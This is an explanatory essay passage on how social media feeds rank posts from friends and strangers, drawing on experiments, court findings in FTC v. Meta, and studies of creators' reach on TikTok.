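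This tendency to copy visible approval is called herding. *Do More Likes Lead to More Clicks?* (Huang and Lin, 2025) reports a field experiment in which the first like on an ad significantly increased both clicks and further likes, though the effect on clicks diminished as likes accumulated. If early likes produce later ones, fifty likes are less informative than fifty separate judgements would be. Herding affects both friend-based and predicted-interest ranking. Under Facebook's early formula, each friend's reaction raised a post's score, and a model that predicts interest learns from likes that people gave partly because they saw other likes.

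### Corrections from friends and strangers

If reputation keeps people honest, it should matter who corrects them. Some evidence comes from Twitter, where users sometimes reply to a false claim with a link to a fact-checking site. Hannak, Margolin and colleagues collected about 1,600 of these replies for *Get Back! You Don't Know Me Like That* (2014). Strangers wrote half of them, and about 30% came from people who followed the person they corrected and were followed back. Most got no response, but users were over three times as likely to respond to a mutual follower as to anyone else.

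In a later study, Drew Margolin of Cornell University and his colleagues looked at whether people accepted the correction. According to Poynter (2017), they found 229 cases between 2012 and 2014 in which the person who had spread the falsehood replied. These people accepted 73% of corrections from friends and 39% from strangers. Cornell University's *Twitter followers use friendships to fight fake news* reports that political rumours were harder to correct than others, but a correction from a follower helped there too. Margolin's explanation was that "people don't want to look foolish in front of their friends".

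These percentages leave out everyone who ignored the correction. Friends may also pick better times to correct someone than strangers do, or correct people who are more willing to listen.

Martel, Mosleh and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem in *Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online* by assigning the tie at random. Their Twitter bots, which looked like ordinary Democrats or Republicans, sent corrections to 1,586 people who had shared false political stories. A day earlier, some of the bots had followed the person and liked three of their tweets. When the bot appeared to share the person's politics, the follow and likes raised the chance of any reaction to the correction by 6.6 percentage points. Reactions that resisted the correction rose by 5.2 points and those that accepted it by 1.4 points, but the smaller increase and the difference between the two could each be due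 to chance. When the bot appeared to support the other party, 18% of the corrections failed to arrive, probably because many people had blocked the bot after it followed them.

In follow-up surveys, people said they felt more obliged to answer someone who follows them. A follow from an unknown account can therefore prompt a reply, but Martel and colleagues give little reason to think it makes people admit a mistake. They did not test real friendships, in which both people have something to lose. The stronger claim, that friends make each other more accurate, still rests on observational data.

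### What friends pass on

Carl's reputation with his friends depends on what they approve of, which may have little to do with accuracy. In *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media*, Marie and Petersen (2025) studied 1,308 American Twitter users, most of whom said their followers shared their politics. The more like-minded users thought their followers were, the more they shared news that favoured their own side. Users who were one standard deviation higher on this measure shared about 47% more links to reputable sites that favoured their side, and about 26% fewer to reputable sites that favoured the other. For sites known to publish false news, the direction of the association depended on the statistical method. In two online experiments, though, a like-minded audience made people more willing to share both true and false stories that suited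 their side, partly because they wanted their followers to like them.

The collateral argument reverses if nearly all of Carl's friends support the same party. Sharing a false story about the other party then puts few of his friendships at risk, and sharing an accurate but unwelcome story might endanger more of them. He still has a stake in what he shares, but it gives him a reason to share what his friends want to hear.

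In the largest test of what reshares contribute, Facebook gave a random group of consenting users feeds with no reshared posts for three months during the 2020 US election campaign. Guess and colleagues found that these users saw substantially less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources. They clicked and reacted less overall, and clicked less on partisan news. They also knew less about the news at the end, although the researchers are unsure how far that result applies to Facebook users in general. Political polarisation and other political attitudes did not change detectably.

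Removing reshares from people's feeds reduced both useful news and unreliable material, so friends and other connections had been passing on both. The drop in unreliable material is hard to reconcile with memories of the old feed as a place where trusted people filtered out the rubbish. Attitudes stayed the same, which makes it harder to blame sharing between friends for political hostility. The experiment compared feeds with and without reshares before Reels reached Facebook, so it does not show how recommended posts from strangers would have done in place of the reshares. A separate experiment from the same project tested chronological feeds.

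*Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026), a recent paper from this project, helps gauge how much harm from misinformation friends could have prevented or caused. It used data on all active American adults on the two platforms to count posts from Pages, groups, websites and public Instagram accounts that had repeatedly published misinformation. The average user saw relatively little of this material, and a small part of the population saw much of it. In an experiment lasting several months, the platforms cut this exposure by about 70% for consenting users. This had no measurable effect on any of the many outcomes the researchers had specified in advance, even among people who had previously seen a lot of it.

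The result weakens the case for relying on friends to filter out this content. A platform could remove most of it without their help, and doing so changed little that the researchers could measure. The result also weakens the opposite claim, that friends changed each other's politics by sharing such material, at least over a few months. Neither experiment measured whether people lost money or made bad health decisions because of something they read, and a trustworthy recommendation might matter more in those cases.

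### What a model can recover

The resemblance between friends is the easiest part of the signal to replace. Bakshy and colleagues found that people responded more to things their close friends liked even when no name appeared. A ranking model can use that pattern without showing it to anyone, and it can find thousands of strangers who resemble Ben more closely than Carl does. The model can probably predict whether Ben will enjoy the removal-van video better than his friends can.

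The ranking system can also recover some of Carl's judgement. Platforms record what people share, so if Ben usually enjoys what Carl passes on, a model can learn that from Ben's history. But once the system combines Carl's share with many other people's, Ben learns only that the video came up in his feed. If he saw Carl's name, he could allow for Carl's weakness for conspiracy theories or his expert knowledge of plumbing.

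A platform could restore the friend's name by printing "Carl liked this" under a recommended post, and the ad experiments suggest that some people would respond. But this can exaggerate what Carl did. In the Facebook ads, a person who had liked a Page once could appear beside its ads repeatedly, so he seemed to his friends to endorse ads he may never have seen. A reshare at least means that Carl chose to show his friends that particular post.

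A friend who recommends something to Ben risks losing Ben's good opinion, and a prediction carries no such risk. A model may correctly predict that Ben will watch a mattress advert to the end and even buy the mattress. If it falls apart, nobody Ben knows has lost his good opinion, and he has no friend to complain to. The company may lose some of his business, but he probably won't remember which post sold him the mattress. Better data about Ben would not change this, because a recommender has a stake only if they suffer when the recommendation is bad.

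How much people lose when that stake disappears depends on the kind of post. For short, funny videos the loss is probably close to zero, because viewers can judge them for themselves in a few seconds. The loss is likely larger for claims that are hard to check and harmful to get wrong, if they come from a close friend who knows something about the subject. Few of the three hundred people on a typical friend list meet that description. In the 2010 voting experiment, the average user had about ten close friends, and they accounted for all the detectable spread of voting from one person to another.

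## What people say they want and what their behaviour predicts

When Ben follows a cycling club, he tells the platform that he wants to keep seeing the club's posts. When he watches a stranger's crash video to the end late at night, he may want more crash videos, or he may just be tired. Economists distinguish between stated preferences, what people say they want, and revealed preferences, what an observer infers from their behaviour. A chronological feed relies on the follow list, which is a kind of statement. Predicted-interest ranking relies mostly on behaviour, including many small actions that the user never meant as requests.

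Following an account is a clumsy way to state a preference. Ben can't get the club's repair tips without also getting posts about its committee elections, and he may have befriended a colleague only because refusing would have been awkward. He made most of these choices years ago. His viewing history is up to date, covers every topic and takes him no extra effort to provide. So a platform trying to please him has good reasons to look at what he does, as long as his behaviour matches his wishes.

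### Two selves, one record

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of a platform that is trying to make its users happy but can see only what they do. The paper introduces the problem with an example similar to this one. A host sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may be delighted, or he may have been hoping that somebody would take the bowl away. If he had emptied a bowl of salad, the host could be more confident that he wanted a refill.

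In the model, each user has an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a deliberate self, which thinks ahead about whether the visit is worth the time. The platform records the behaviour of both selves in a single history.

While Ben's deliberate self is still interested, each item gives him an average value v, and the time it takes would have been worth W to him elsewhere. After each item there is a probability q that he still wants more. Once he has had enough, further items give him nothing, but he may not leave at once. With probability p, the item in front of him tempts his impulsive self on to the next one, and he gets away only when an item fails to do this. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. On average:

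items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the part with q covers the items Ben wanted, and the part with p covers the items he watched after he'd had enough. If the net value would be negative, his deliberate self doesn't open the app.

The table applies the formulas to three invented feeds, with W set at 1.

| Feed | v | q | p | Items he wanted | Items after he had enough | Total viewed | Net value |
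|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: friends' updates | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.25 | 5.25 | 4.75 |
| B: very moreish videos | 2.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| C: videos on a lasting interest | 2.0 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 7 |

Ben watches over 70% more items on feed B than on feed A, and the ones he wants are each worth slightly more to him. He still gets less than half as much value from B, because he spends the time it takes to watch four items on things he no longer wants. A platform that compared the two feeds would see longer visits on B and give it to everybody. Ben stays on feed C exactly as long as on B and gets more than three times as much value from it, but the platform can't tell B from C by the length of his visits.

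If the platform makes feed B even more moreish, Ben's visits get longer until p reaches 6/7, or about 0.86. At that point he watches eleven items and gains nothing, and beyond it he stops opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, engagement always peaks where the user's net value reaches zero. This might explain why some people use an app heavily for years and then suddenly delete their accounts.

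The model contains no measurements of how moreish real feeds are. It also doesn't show that strangers' videos are more moreish or less valuable than friends' posts, and a stream of former classmates' wedding photos can also keep someone up too late. More moreish content can be more valuable too, and Kleinberg and colleagues work through a case in which engagement and value rise together at first and then diverge.

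They also assume that the deliberate self is the one whose wishes count. This is easy to accept when someone regrets an evening spent on the feed. It is less obviously right when someone says in a survey that he wants documentaries and then happily watches videos about removal vans, because he may have given the survey the answer that sounded better.

### What Meta's experiments measured

Meta's evidence of what users said they wanted from friends' posts conflicted with its evidence of how they behaved. The FTC's *Plaintiff Federal Trade Commission's Post-Trial Memorandum* (2025), the closing argument of the US regulator that sued Meta, quotes an internal review of the Facebook feed from October 2021. According to the review, users wanted more posts from friends and from a wider range of friends, and the top complaints about the feed included some about friend content. The FTC also cites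 a 2024 Pew Research Center survey in which over 90% of Facebook users and over 80% of Instagram users said they used the platform to keep up with friends and family.

The experiments measured what users did when Meta changed the apps. In one, Facebook showed some users 20% more friend content and others 20% less. In another, Instagram gave Reels to most users and withheld them from a control group. The US District Court for the District of Columbia relied on both experiments, and it also described a test in which Facebook removed ads for a small group of users.

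| Change | Effect on time spent |
|---|---|
| 20% more friend content on Facebook | Virtually none |
| 20% less friend content on Facebook | Virtually none |
| Reels on Instagram | Up 48% |
| No ads on Facebook | Up 7% |

Instagram users with Reels opened the app over 10% more often than users without it, and were about 5% less likely to stop using the app. Mosseri testified that no other set of features had done as well in a holdout in his 17 years at the company. A similar experiment on Facebook gave similar results.

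The court concluded that users' actions "tell a different story" from their survey answers. It wrote that users seemed drawn to videos picked for them, "not marginal posts from marginal friends", and it saw Meta as "giving its customers what they want". It added that Reels carried fewer ads than the rest of the app and cost Meta revenue in the short term, so Meta had no obvious motive to force the videos on unwilling viewers.

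The FTC argued that people still opened Meta's apps for their friends and that Meta used strangers' videos to keep them there longer. Almost nobody used the apps only for Reels, according to data that the FTC described as unrebutted. The FTC also argued that Reels mostly added to the time people spent on the apps and took little from the main feed or from Stories, the posts that vanish after a day. If so, the court could infer little from demand for Reels about demand for friends' posts, because users did not give up one for the other. Users had also complained when Instagram increased recommendations, and Meta's staff concluded that recommendations "should not displace friends and family content".

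### What time spent can show

The holdout result is strong evidence that people will watch a lot of Reels when they can. If most users had found the videos annoying, they probably wouldn't have spent 50% more time on Instagram. It is harder to tell from this figure whether they were glad they spent the extra time, since Ben also watches more on both feed B and feed C.

How often people open the app is more informative. In the model, the deliberate self decides whether to start a visit, and the impulsive self can only prolong it. The rise of over 10% in openings and the fall in the number of people who quit therefore support the court's reading better than the more famous 48% rise in total time does. But real people also open apps out of habit, so this evidence is ambiguous too. Most of the added time came from longer visits. If openings rose by about 10% and total time by 48%, the average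 visit became about a third longer (1.48 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 1.35), which could reflect greater interest or greater moreishness.

The test of friends' posts gives the court less support. If users had preferred strangers' videos to their friends' posts, and if time tracked this preference, people who saw fewer friends' posts should have stayed longer. But over the range Facebook tested, time spent neither rose nor fell with the share of friends' posts. Kleinberg and colleagues' formula for items viewed does not include v, the average value of an item, so more friends' posts could have made every visit more worthwhile without making it longer. Someone who opens Facebook to see how his cousins are doing may leave sooner once he has found out. The same result would also appear if users did not care about the extra posts.

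The test also changed the feed only modestly. The results appear in the October 2021 review, from a time when friends and other people the user followed still supplied about half of Facebook views. A 20% change would have meant sixty or forty such posts in a hundred instead of fifty. Facebook had presumably already put the friends' posts it rated highest near the top, so the additional ones were probably duller. The test can't show what would happen if friends' posts disappeared or if they filled the feed again.

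The court accepted that users dislike ads, yet removing all ads raised time on Facebook by only 7%. The court inferred that the dislike is slight, and noted that fewer than 0.01% of users took up the paid, ad-free versions that European regulators require Meta to offer. That inference is reasonable, but the ad result also shows that a preference nobody disputes can have a small effect on time spent. A null result for friends' posts is therefore weak evidence that users did not want them.

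Surveys have their own weaknesses. The FTC pointed to falling scores on Meta's regular surveys, which asked whether users were satisfied and thought the company cared about them. The court found that these scores mainly followed news coverage. They rose when Zuckerberg announced that he would give away much of his wealth, and they differed widely between countries where people used identical apps. A request for more posts from friends is more specific than an opinion of the company, so the news probably affects it less. But people can make that request without giving anything up, and they may be thinking only of their ten closest friends when they have three hundred others.

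Even a deliberate decision to return to an app may not show that a person is better off with it. In *Social media, wasting time, and product traps* (2026), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein reviews three studies of how people value social media. In one, many young people would have demanded a significant amount of money to give up Instagram or TikTok, but would also have paid to remove the apps from their whole community. They wanted to be on the apps because the others were. Another study found that people would pay far less to use a platform than they would demand to stop using it.

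A holdout experiment can't detect this kind of trap, because it changes the app for a small group while everyone else keeps using it as before. The trap would probably also affect friend-based feeds, perhaps more strongly, since people join those because their friends have.

### Why friends' posts became scarce

Meta's main explanation for the decline in friends' posts is that people stopped writing them. An internal Instagram presentation said ranking was "unlikely" to have caused the fall in these posts' share of the feed and attributed it to a shortage: "We are running out of [friends and family] inventory to show our users." Facebook staff thought that increasing the number of friends' posts in the feed was "almost impossible" with public posting in decline. The US District Court for the District of Columbia accepted this explanation.

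It traced the shortage to changes in how people talk to one another. The share of Americans who owned a smartphone rose from 35% in 2011 to 91% in 2024. Group chats let people send news to a few close friends without sending it to a thousand acquaintances, and posting to everyone came to seem less normal. On this account, much of what friends used to put in the feed still reaches the people who care about it, through private messages. Someone who asks for more friends' posts in a survey may already be getting that news elsewhere.

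A second explanation is that people's friend lists are out of date. In an April 2022 email thread quoted by the court, a Meta executive wrote that many people's "friend graphs are stale" and lack the friends whose news would interest them. Somebody who joined Facebook at university may still be connected to a person they met at one party in 2009. If stale lists are the problem, the follow list no longer reflects what users want to see, and even plenty of posts from friends would not satisfy them. Asking users to update their lists might help in that case, but it would do little about a shortage of new posts.

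The FTC also blamed Meta's own choices, arguing that showing more ads and investing too little in friend sharing had slowed the growth of friend content. According to an internal document the FTC cites, Facebook had become "meaningfully less effective" by 2019 at helping people check in on friends and share their own news. In early 2022, executives called friend sharing a big asset but said "we're not investing as much in it".

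Ranking could have contributed to a shortage of friends' posts. Suppose Facebook shows Ana's news about her flat to fewer of her friends because a video is more likely to hold their attention. She gets two comments instead of ten, and the next time she has news she sends it to a group chat. Facebook then has fewer of Ana's posts to show and fills the space with more videos, which leaves less room for other friends' posts. After a few years of this, an analyst would find too few friends' posts and could truthfully report that the present ranking system was not hiding them.

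The timing gives this argument some support. According to the FTC, the time each daily user spent on the main feed and Stories had levelled off by 2017 on Facebook and by early 2018 on Instagram, before TikTok had a large American audience. Meta then looked for growth in strangers' posts, because a user's friends write a limited number while strangers post billions of items a day. Meta therefore had a reason to add strangers' posts to the feed whether or not friends were posting less.

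Friends also still post plenty, though not enough to fill the time people now spend on Facebook and Instagram. More than a hundred million Americans post on at least one of the apps each month, and by the FTC's count, the apps' American users saw dozens of pieces of friend content a day in January 2025.

The move to private messaging probably explains a good part of the decline, since a small group chat has advantages over a public post however the feed is ranked. How much the ranking added is unclear. A platform could test this by picking users at random, showing their posts to more of their friends for several months, and checking whether those users post more. The extra replies would have to come from real friends, because the proposed cause is that users get fewer responses from people they know.

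### Asking about one tweet at a time

Time spent and general surveys both leave out what people think of the particular posts in their feeds. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 to rate individual tweets. Participants installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets of their ranked feed while hiding the page from view. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then saw all of these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

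The table gives each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings normally vary. A plus sign means the figure was higher for Twitter's ranked feed than for the chronological one.

| What participants reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| Wanted to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanted to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
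| Author's hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Own anger after reading | +0.27 |
| Own happiness after reading | +0.12 |
| Own view of the other political side after reading | −0.17 |

Overall, people slightly preferred the ranked feed, which counts against the idea that a follow list shows what users want better than any model can. But the advantage was tiny given how much data the system had about each user, and Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site. People said they preferred the political tweets from their follow list to the ones the model chose, which were angrier.

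Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that person had rated highest out of about twenty. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than those in Twitter's ranked feed, and they left readers happier. But partisanship fell almost entirely because the new feed had fewer tweets from the other political side. It also had fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but about as many on the other side. People who deliberately choose their political posts may end up with a more one-sided feed than their clicks would produce.

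This may be peculiar to politics. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with Facebook research by Agan and colleagues that defined groups by race or religion. In that research, ranking by engagement raised people's exposure to their own group, while ranking by stated preference lowered it. The drawback on Twitter also seems fixable. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of the one without hostility to the other side, hostile content fell sharply and the feed did not become more one-sided.

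The audit is the most direct comparison here between a follow list and predicted engagement, but it covers one platform at one time. About half of Twitter's recommendations still came from followed accounts, so the two feeds were more alike than a friends' feed and TikTok would be. Participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The third feed could draw on only about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter had already picked for engagement. A platform with millions to choose from might find civil posts from the other side that people would welcome.

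### Choosing a feed for somebody else

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) compared what young American adults reacted to in a feed with what they said they wanted in one. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal news feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from reliable sources, but in the one-minute feed they were no more likely to react to posts from reliable sources than to the others.

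In interviews, 20 participants aged 19 to 24 arranged 15 posts into a feed for an invented person, such as a 24-year-old activist or a 21-year-old conservative. Their choices therefore reflect what they thought a feed should contain more than what they wanted for themselves. Eleven mentioned trustworthiness or accuracy as a guiding value, and five mentioned entertainment. People may well give more weight to accuracy, and less to entertainment, when choosing for someone else.

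Some posts carried labels such as "Your friend liked" or "Student Club reposted", and participants were more likely to include these posts or move them up. One participant reasoned that if a friend had reposted something, the invented person might want to repost it too. So even when people chose deliberately, with no platform trying to hold their attention, they treated a friend's interest as a reason to show a post.

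Kim and colleagues can't show how common the gap between words and behaviour is, because they left out people who had none. Before the interviews, they excluded only four of 38 otherwise eligible people for this reason, but the gap may be less common than that suggests because their test was easy to meet. Anyone who reacted to a low-quality post and gave its category one coin or less counted as having a gap, and a person who spreads ten coins as evenly as possible over eight posts gives six of them only one coin each.

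Their comparison feed also ranked posts by total reactions from all Facebook users, without adjusting for the individual. Participants found it divisive and shallow, and most were happier with their own. A personalised feed would have been a harder test. Four of the 20 participants arranged the posts much as an engagement-based system would, two of them deliberately. One said that if he ran the company, he would want people to stay as long as possible.

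### Platforms and well-being

If connection with friends is what makes social media worth using, people who mainly use friend-centred platforms might be happier. The *World Happiness Report*, an annual comparison of how satisfied people are with their lives, tested this in 2026. Its second chapter, *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026), divided the platforms in two large Latin American surveys into groups.

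| Group | Mexico, 2021 | 17 countries, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Social connection | WhatsApp, Facebook | WhatsApp, Facebook, LinkedIn |
| Algorithmic content | X, Instagram, TikTok | X, Instagram, TikTok |
| Separate | – | YouTube |

In Mexico, people who used connection platforms more often were more satisfied with their lives. Heavier users of algorithmic platforms reported more negative emotions and more mental health problems. In the 17-country survey, the association with life satisfaction was more favourable for connection platforms in 11 countries, and clearly so in five. It was not clearly more favourable for algorithmic platforms in any country, though heavier use of them was associated with higher life satisfaction in six. Across measures of well-being, the gap between the two kinds of platform was 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, which is small but consistent.

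These are correlations. A person with many close friends has more reason to use WhatsApp and is likely to be happier anyway. Helliwell and colleagues partly addressed this problem by adjusting the Mexican results for how often people met others socially. In the 17 countries, they adjusted for trust, religion, social class and views of the economy, but not for time with friends.

The grouping also only roughly matches how the platforms rank posts. WhatsApp is mainly a messaging app, and in Mexico it was associated with better results on all five measures, compared with three for Facebook. Facebook counts as a connection platform even in 2023–24, when strangers' posts already made up a large part of its feed in the United States. Instagram is in the algorithmic group, although people also use it to follow their friends. The comparison therefore suggests that talking to people one knows is associated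 with a happier life, but it is much weaker evidence of what happens when an app changes how it ranks posts.

Helliwell and colleagues found a related pattern among 15-year-olds in 47 countries. Life satisfaction was highest among those who spent under an hour a day on social media, gaming or browsing for fun. For communication, news, learning and making content, it was highest at one to three hours a day. The survey did not cover whose posts the students saw on social media. Girls' life satisfaction correlated about four times as strongly with a sense of belonging at school as with hours on social media, and the difference was even larger for boys.

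Facebook does well in the Latin American surveys but badly in a study that Sunstein reviews. Participants were more anxious and depressed when they used Facebook and happier during a month without it, yet they would still have demanded a significant amount of money to stay off it for another month. Evidence from people who gave up the app deserves more weight on cause and effect than a survey of who uses it. But the study measured the effect of the whole app, including friends, groups, ads and recommended posts, so the harm could come from any of them.

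## Who gets an audience when followers no longer decide

Suppose Ana starts making short films about mending bicycles. On a friend-based feed, her followers are her first viewers, and she reaches other people only if some of those viewers reshare the film. Let F be the number of followers who see it, r the fraction of viewers who reshare it, and f the number of new people each reshare reaches. As long as r × f is below 1:

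views = F + F(r × f) + F(r × f)² + … = F / (1 − r × f)

If one viewer in 500 reshares the film and each reshare reaches 200 people, r × f is 0.4. With 200 followers, Ana gets about 333 views, and with ten followers she gets about 17. A better film would raise r, but for any given film, doubling her followers doubles her views. Predicted-interest ranking instead gives her a first audience even if nobody follows her.

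### A trial for every post

Instagram's *Helping Creators Find New Audiences* (2024) describes how reels are given an audience. Instagram first checks that a video is original, has no visible watermark and meets the rules for recommended posts. It then shows the video to a small group of people it expects to enjoy it, whether or not they follow the account. The videos that do best go to a slightly wider audience, the best of those to a wider one still, and so on. Instagram previously ranked recommended reels mainly by how an account's followers responded, and it acknowledged that the largest accounts often got the most reach as a result. Social Media Today reports that the new procedure is now fully in place.

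Tech Brew (2020) described a similar process at TikTok, which showed each new clip to a small group of users, mixed in with more popular clips. In *And You Will Know Us by the Company We Keep*, the technology essayist Eugene Wei put this group at a few hundred users. A video that does well with them still has to match each further viewer's predicted tastes.

The result of a small trial depends heavily on luck. Suppose a film needs 25 likes from 200 test viewers to be shown more widely. If 12% of all users would like it, it will get 24 likes on average and pass slightly less than half the time. A weaker film that only 10% would like still passes about one time in seven. These numbers are invented, but any test on a few hundred people will reject some good posts and promote some mediocre ones. Later rounds are larger, so they are more accurate, but a film that fails the first round never reaches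 them.

### The case for letting strangers decide

Wei agrees that a follow list is a poor guide to a person's interests, and adds that people rarely remove anyone from it because unfollowing someone they might meet is awkward. Authors did not always earn their followings, either. Twitter showed its early lists of suggested accounts to every newcomer, and some people on those lists ended up with millions of followers. Wei calls this "a massive social capital subsidy".

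A following can also restrict what an author posts. Wei thinks Facebook's troubles began when everyone's mother joined, since people post differently once everyone they know can see their posts. If Ana's audience is strangers who like bicycles, she can post about brake cables without boring her cousins.

*The End of Social Media and the Rise of Recommendation Media* (Mignano, 2022) makes a broader version of the case. Mignano, who co-founded the podcasting company Anchor, defines social media by guaranteed distribution, meaning that an author with followers gets an audience whatever the quality of the post. He sees this as a popularity contest. In "recommendation media" the platform picks the best post for each viewer, so the celebrity Kylie Jenner's 360 million Instagram followers were "simply worth less". He also expected recommendation media to be safer, because networks of friends spread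 harmful posts as readily as good ones, and a platform that has promised nobody an audience can more easily withhold one.

### How much followers still count

View counts fit the idea that TikTok tries almost every post on a small audience. In *Just Another Hour on TikTok*, Steel, Ruths and colleagues (2025) collected nearly all the publicly available posts from one hour in April 2024, more than five million. Posts averaged 2,533 views, but the most common count was only about 100. A newcomer can therefore expect some viewers, but usually not many.

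*#TulsaFlop* (2020), a study of TikTok activity around a Trump rally in Tulsa, found a correlation of 0.48 between a video's plays and its author's follower count, and 0.86 between plays and likes. It took this as evidence that each video gains views through the response it gets. But people have to see a video before they can like it, so plays would produce likes under any ranking system, which weakens the comparison.

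Tian, Dew and Iyengar (2022), in *Mega or Micro?*, tried to isolate the effect of follower count on views. They tracked about half a million TikTok videos from late 2020 and early 2021, and used a model to compare videos with similar images, sound, text and editing. They measured the effect as an elasticity, the percentage by which views rise when followers rise by 1%. The elasticity is 1 in the formula for Ana's friend-based feed, and it would be 0 if followers made no difference.

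Across 30 advertising campaigns, the estimated elasticity of views with respect to followers ranged from 0.03 to 0.68, depending on the campaign and the size of the account. Doubling an author's followers would raise views by about 2% at the low end and about 60% at the high end. On average, the effect was largest at around 4,000 followers. Small differences in elasticity still add up over a wide range of account sizes. For one Walmart video, the model predicted several thousand views from a small account and more than a million from a very large one.

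These estimates may be too high. To isolate the effect of followers, Tian and colleagues used the likes on an author's earlier videos, assuming that past success affects new views only through followers or other factors they had measured. That assumption relies partly on TikTok's repeated statement that earlier hits are not a direct factor in its recommendations (TikTok, 2023). But if Ana is funny in a way the study didn't measure, her talent will raise both her past likes and her present views, and the estimated effect of followers will include some of the effect of her talent. The videos also came from trending topics, and half were by accounts with more than 60,000 followers.

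Established creators may notice little difference between platforms. In *The Gender Gap in Science Communication on TikTok and YouTube* (2025), videos by leading science communicators averaged 0.25 views per follower on TikTok and 0.21 on YouTube. The platform seems to matter more for less popular creators. *Shorter Is Different* (2024) compares Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, with Bilibili, where videos tend to be longer. Creators whose videos usually drew few views were more likely to have a hit on Kuaishou, although video length may explain some of the difference.

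Established status came to count for less on Twitter, but quality did not obviously replace it. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2026) studied feeds from the months after Elon Musk bought the company. Businesses, officials and others whom Twitter had verified under its old rules got less exposure in the ranked feed than other accounts. Right-leaning accounts gained exposure, probably because they posted more agitating material and because Musk, the most central account in the network, paid attention to them.

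### Six rankings in a simulated network

Real platforms change their ranking and their users' networks at the same time. Morini, Pansanella and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of the two in *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* by simulating 1,000 users for 30 days. A few users had many connections and most had few. The simulated users reacted to posts at random, so any inequality came from the ranking, the network or chance rather than the quality of the posts.

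The table gives inequality as a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gets equal exposure and close to 1 when a few get nearly all of it. The rankings that favour followed accounts, by date or popularity, reserve up to 60% of the feed for those accounts.

| Ranking | Posts that reached anyone | Inequality among posts | Inequality among authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest first, whole platform | 38.5% | 0.68 | 0.32 |
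| Most popular, whole platform | 1.8% | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Liked by similar users | 99.4% | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Newest first, favouring followed accounts | 93.1% | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Most popular, favouring followed accounts | 74.3% | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Mixed signals, including follows | 97.6% | 0.46 | Slightly above 0.37 |

Using the follower graph put far more posts into circulation, because each post competed with others in a small circle instead of with the whole platform. But when combined with popularity, the graph favoured authors who were already well connected. The best-connected 5% of authors reached a share of users up to about 40 percentage points higher than in a newest-first feed of followed accounts, while most other authors lost reach. The mixed ranking had a similar but much weaker bias.

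Ranking posts by popularity across the whole platform made exposure depend almost entirely on chance, and did not favour well-connected users. The reactions a post collected in its first two hours were random, yet their correlation with its later exposure was 0.98.

The third row is the closest match to predicted-interest ranking and also the most equal, but its equality depends heavily on the random reactions. Real users share tastes, and Morini and colleagues cite earlier research in which the same method favoured already popular items. A staged trial also resembles popularity ranking, since early reactions decide later exposure. TikTok probably lies somewhere between the second and third rows. The follower graph's advantage may not hold on a large platform either. When the researchers raised the number of users to 10,000, popularity ranking within the follower graph became nearly as concentrated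 as popularity ranking without it.

### An audience to count on

When accounts can find an audience without a following, those that have one can't rely on it. Guinaudeau, Munger and Votta (2022) studied nearly two million videos from 11,546 political TikTok accounts in *Fifteen Seconds of Fame*. An account's most popular video had 64 times as many views as its typical one, compared with 40 times on YouTube, according to Penn State's *TikTok lowers barriers to virality, keeps tight control through algorithm*. The YouTube figure comes from only 33 leading channels, whose view counts may be steadier than most.

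The researchers expect this to exhaust authors, because those without a secure audience have to keep posting in the hope of another hit. They inferred the burnout from viewing patterns and did not measure it. Creator Handbook, a site for people who make videos for a living, gives the example of a newcomer whose video got ten million views. He probably couldn't live on it, because he had no way to reach those viewers again. By contrast, an author with 5,000 dependable readers can sell them a book or spend a month on something difficult.

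When Ana's views fall, she can't tell whether viewers have tired of her films or TikTok has stopped showing them. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) explains that views per follower depend both on how widely the platform distributes a video and on how people respond to it, and that only the platform's own records can separate the two.

In his newsletter Stratechery, the analyst Ben Thompson concluded in 2022 that small creators would gain views but not power. If one of them leaves, the platform can show somebody else's video instead. A star whose fans open the app to see her is harder to replace.

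### Accounts nobody chose

Follow lists also limited spam. A spammer with no followers had to trick people into following him, buy an audience or steal one before anybody saw his posts. When a feed tests every eligible post on some viewers, he can make more posts instead. If one post in a thousand takes off, Ana, who makes three films a week, would wait more than six years on average for a hit. *Dream machine* (2026) cites a report that one company, Inception Point AI, was producing 3,000 podcast episodes a week. At the same odds, a video operation working at that rate could expect three hits a week.

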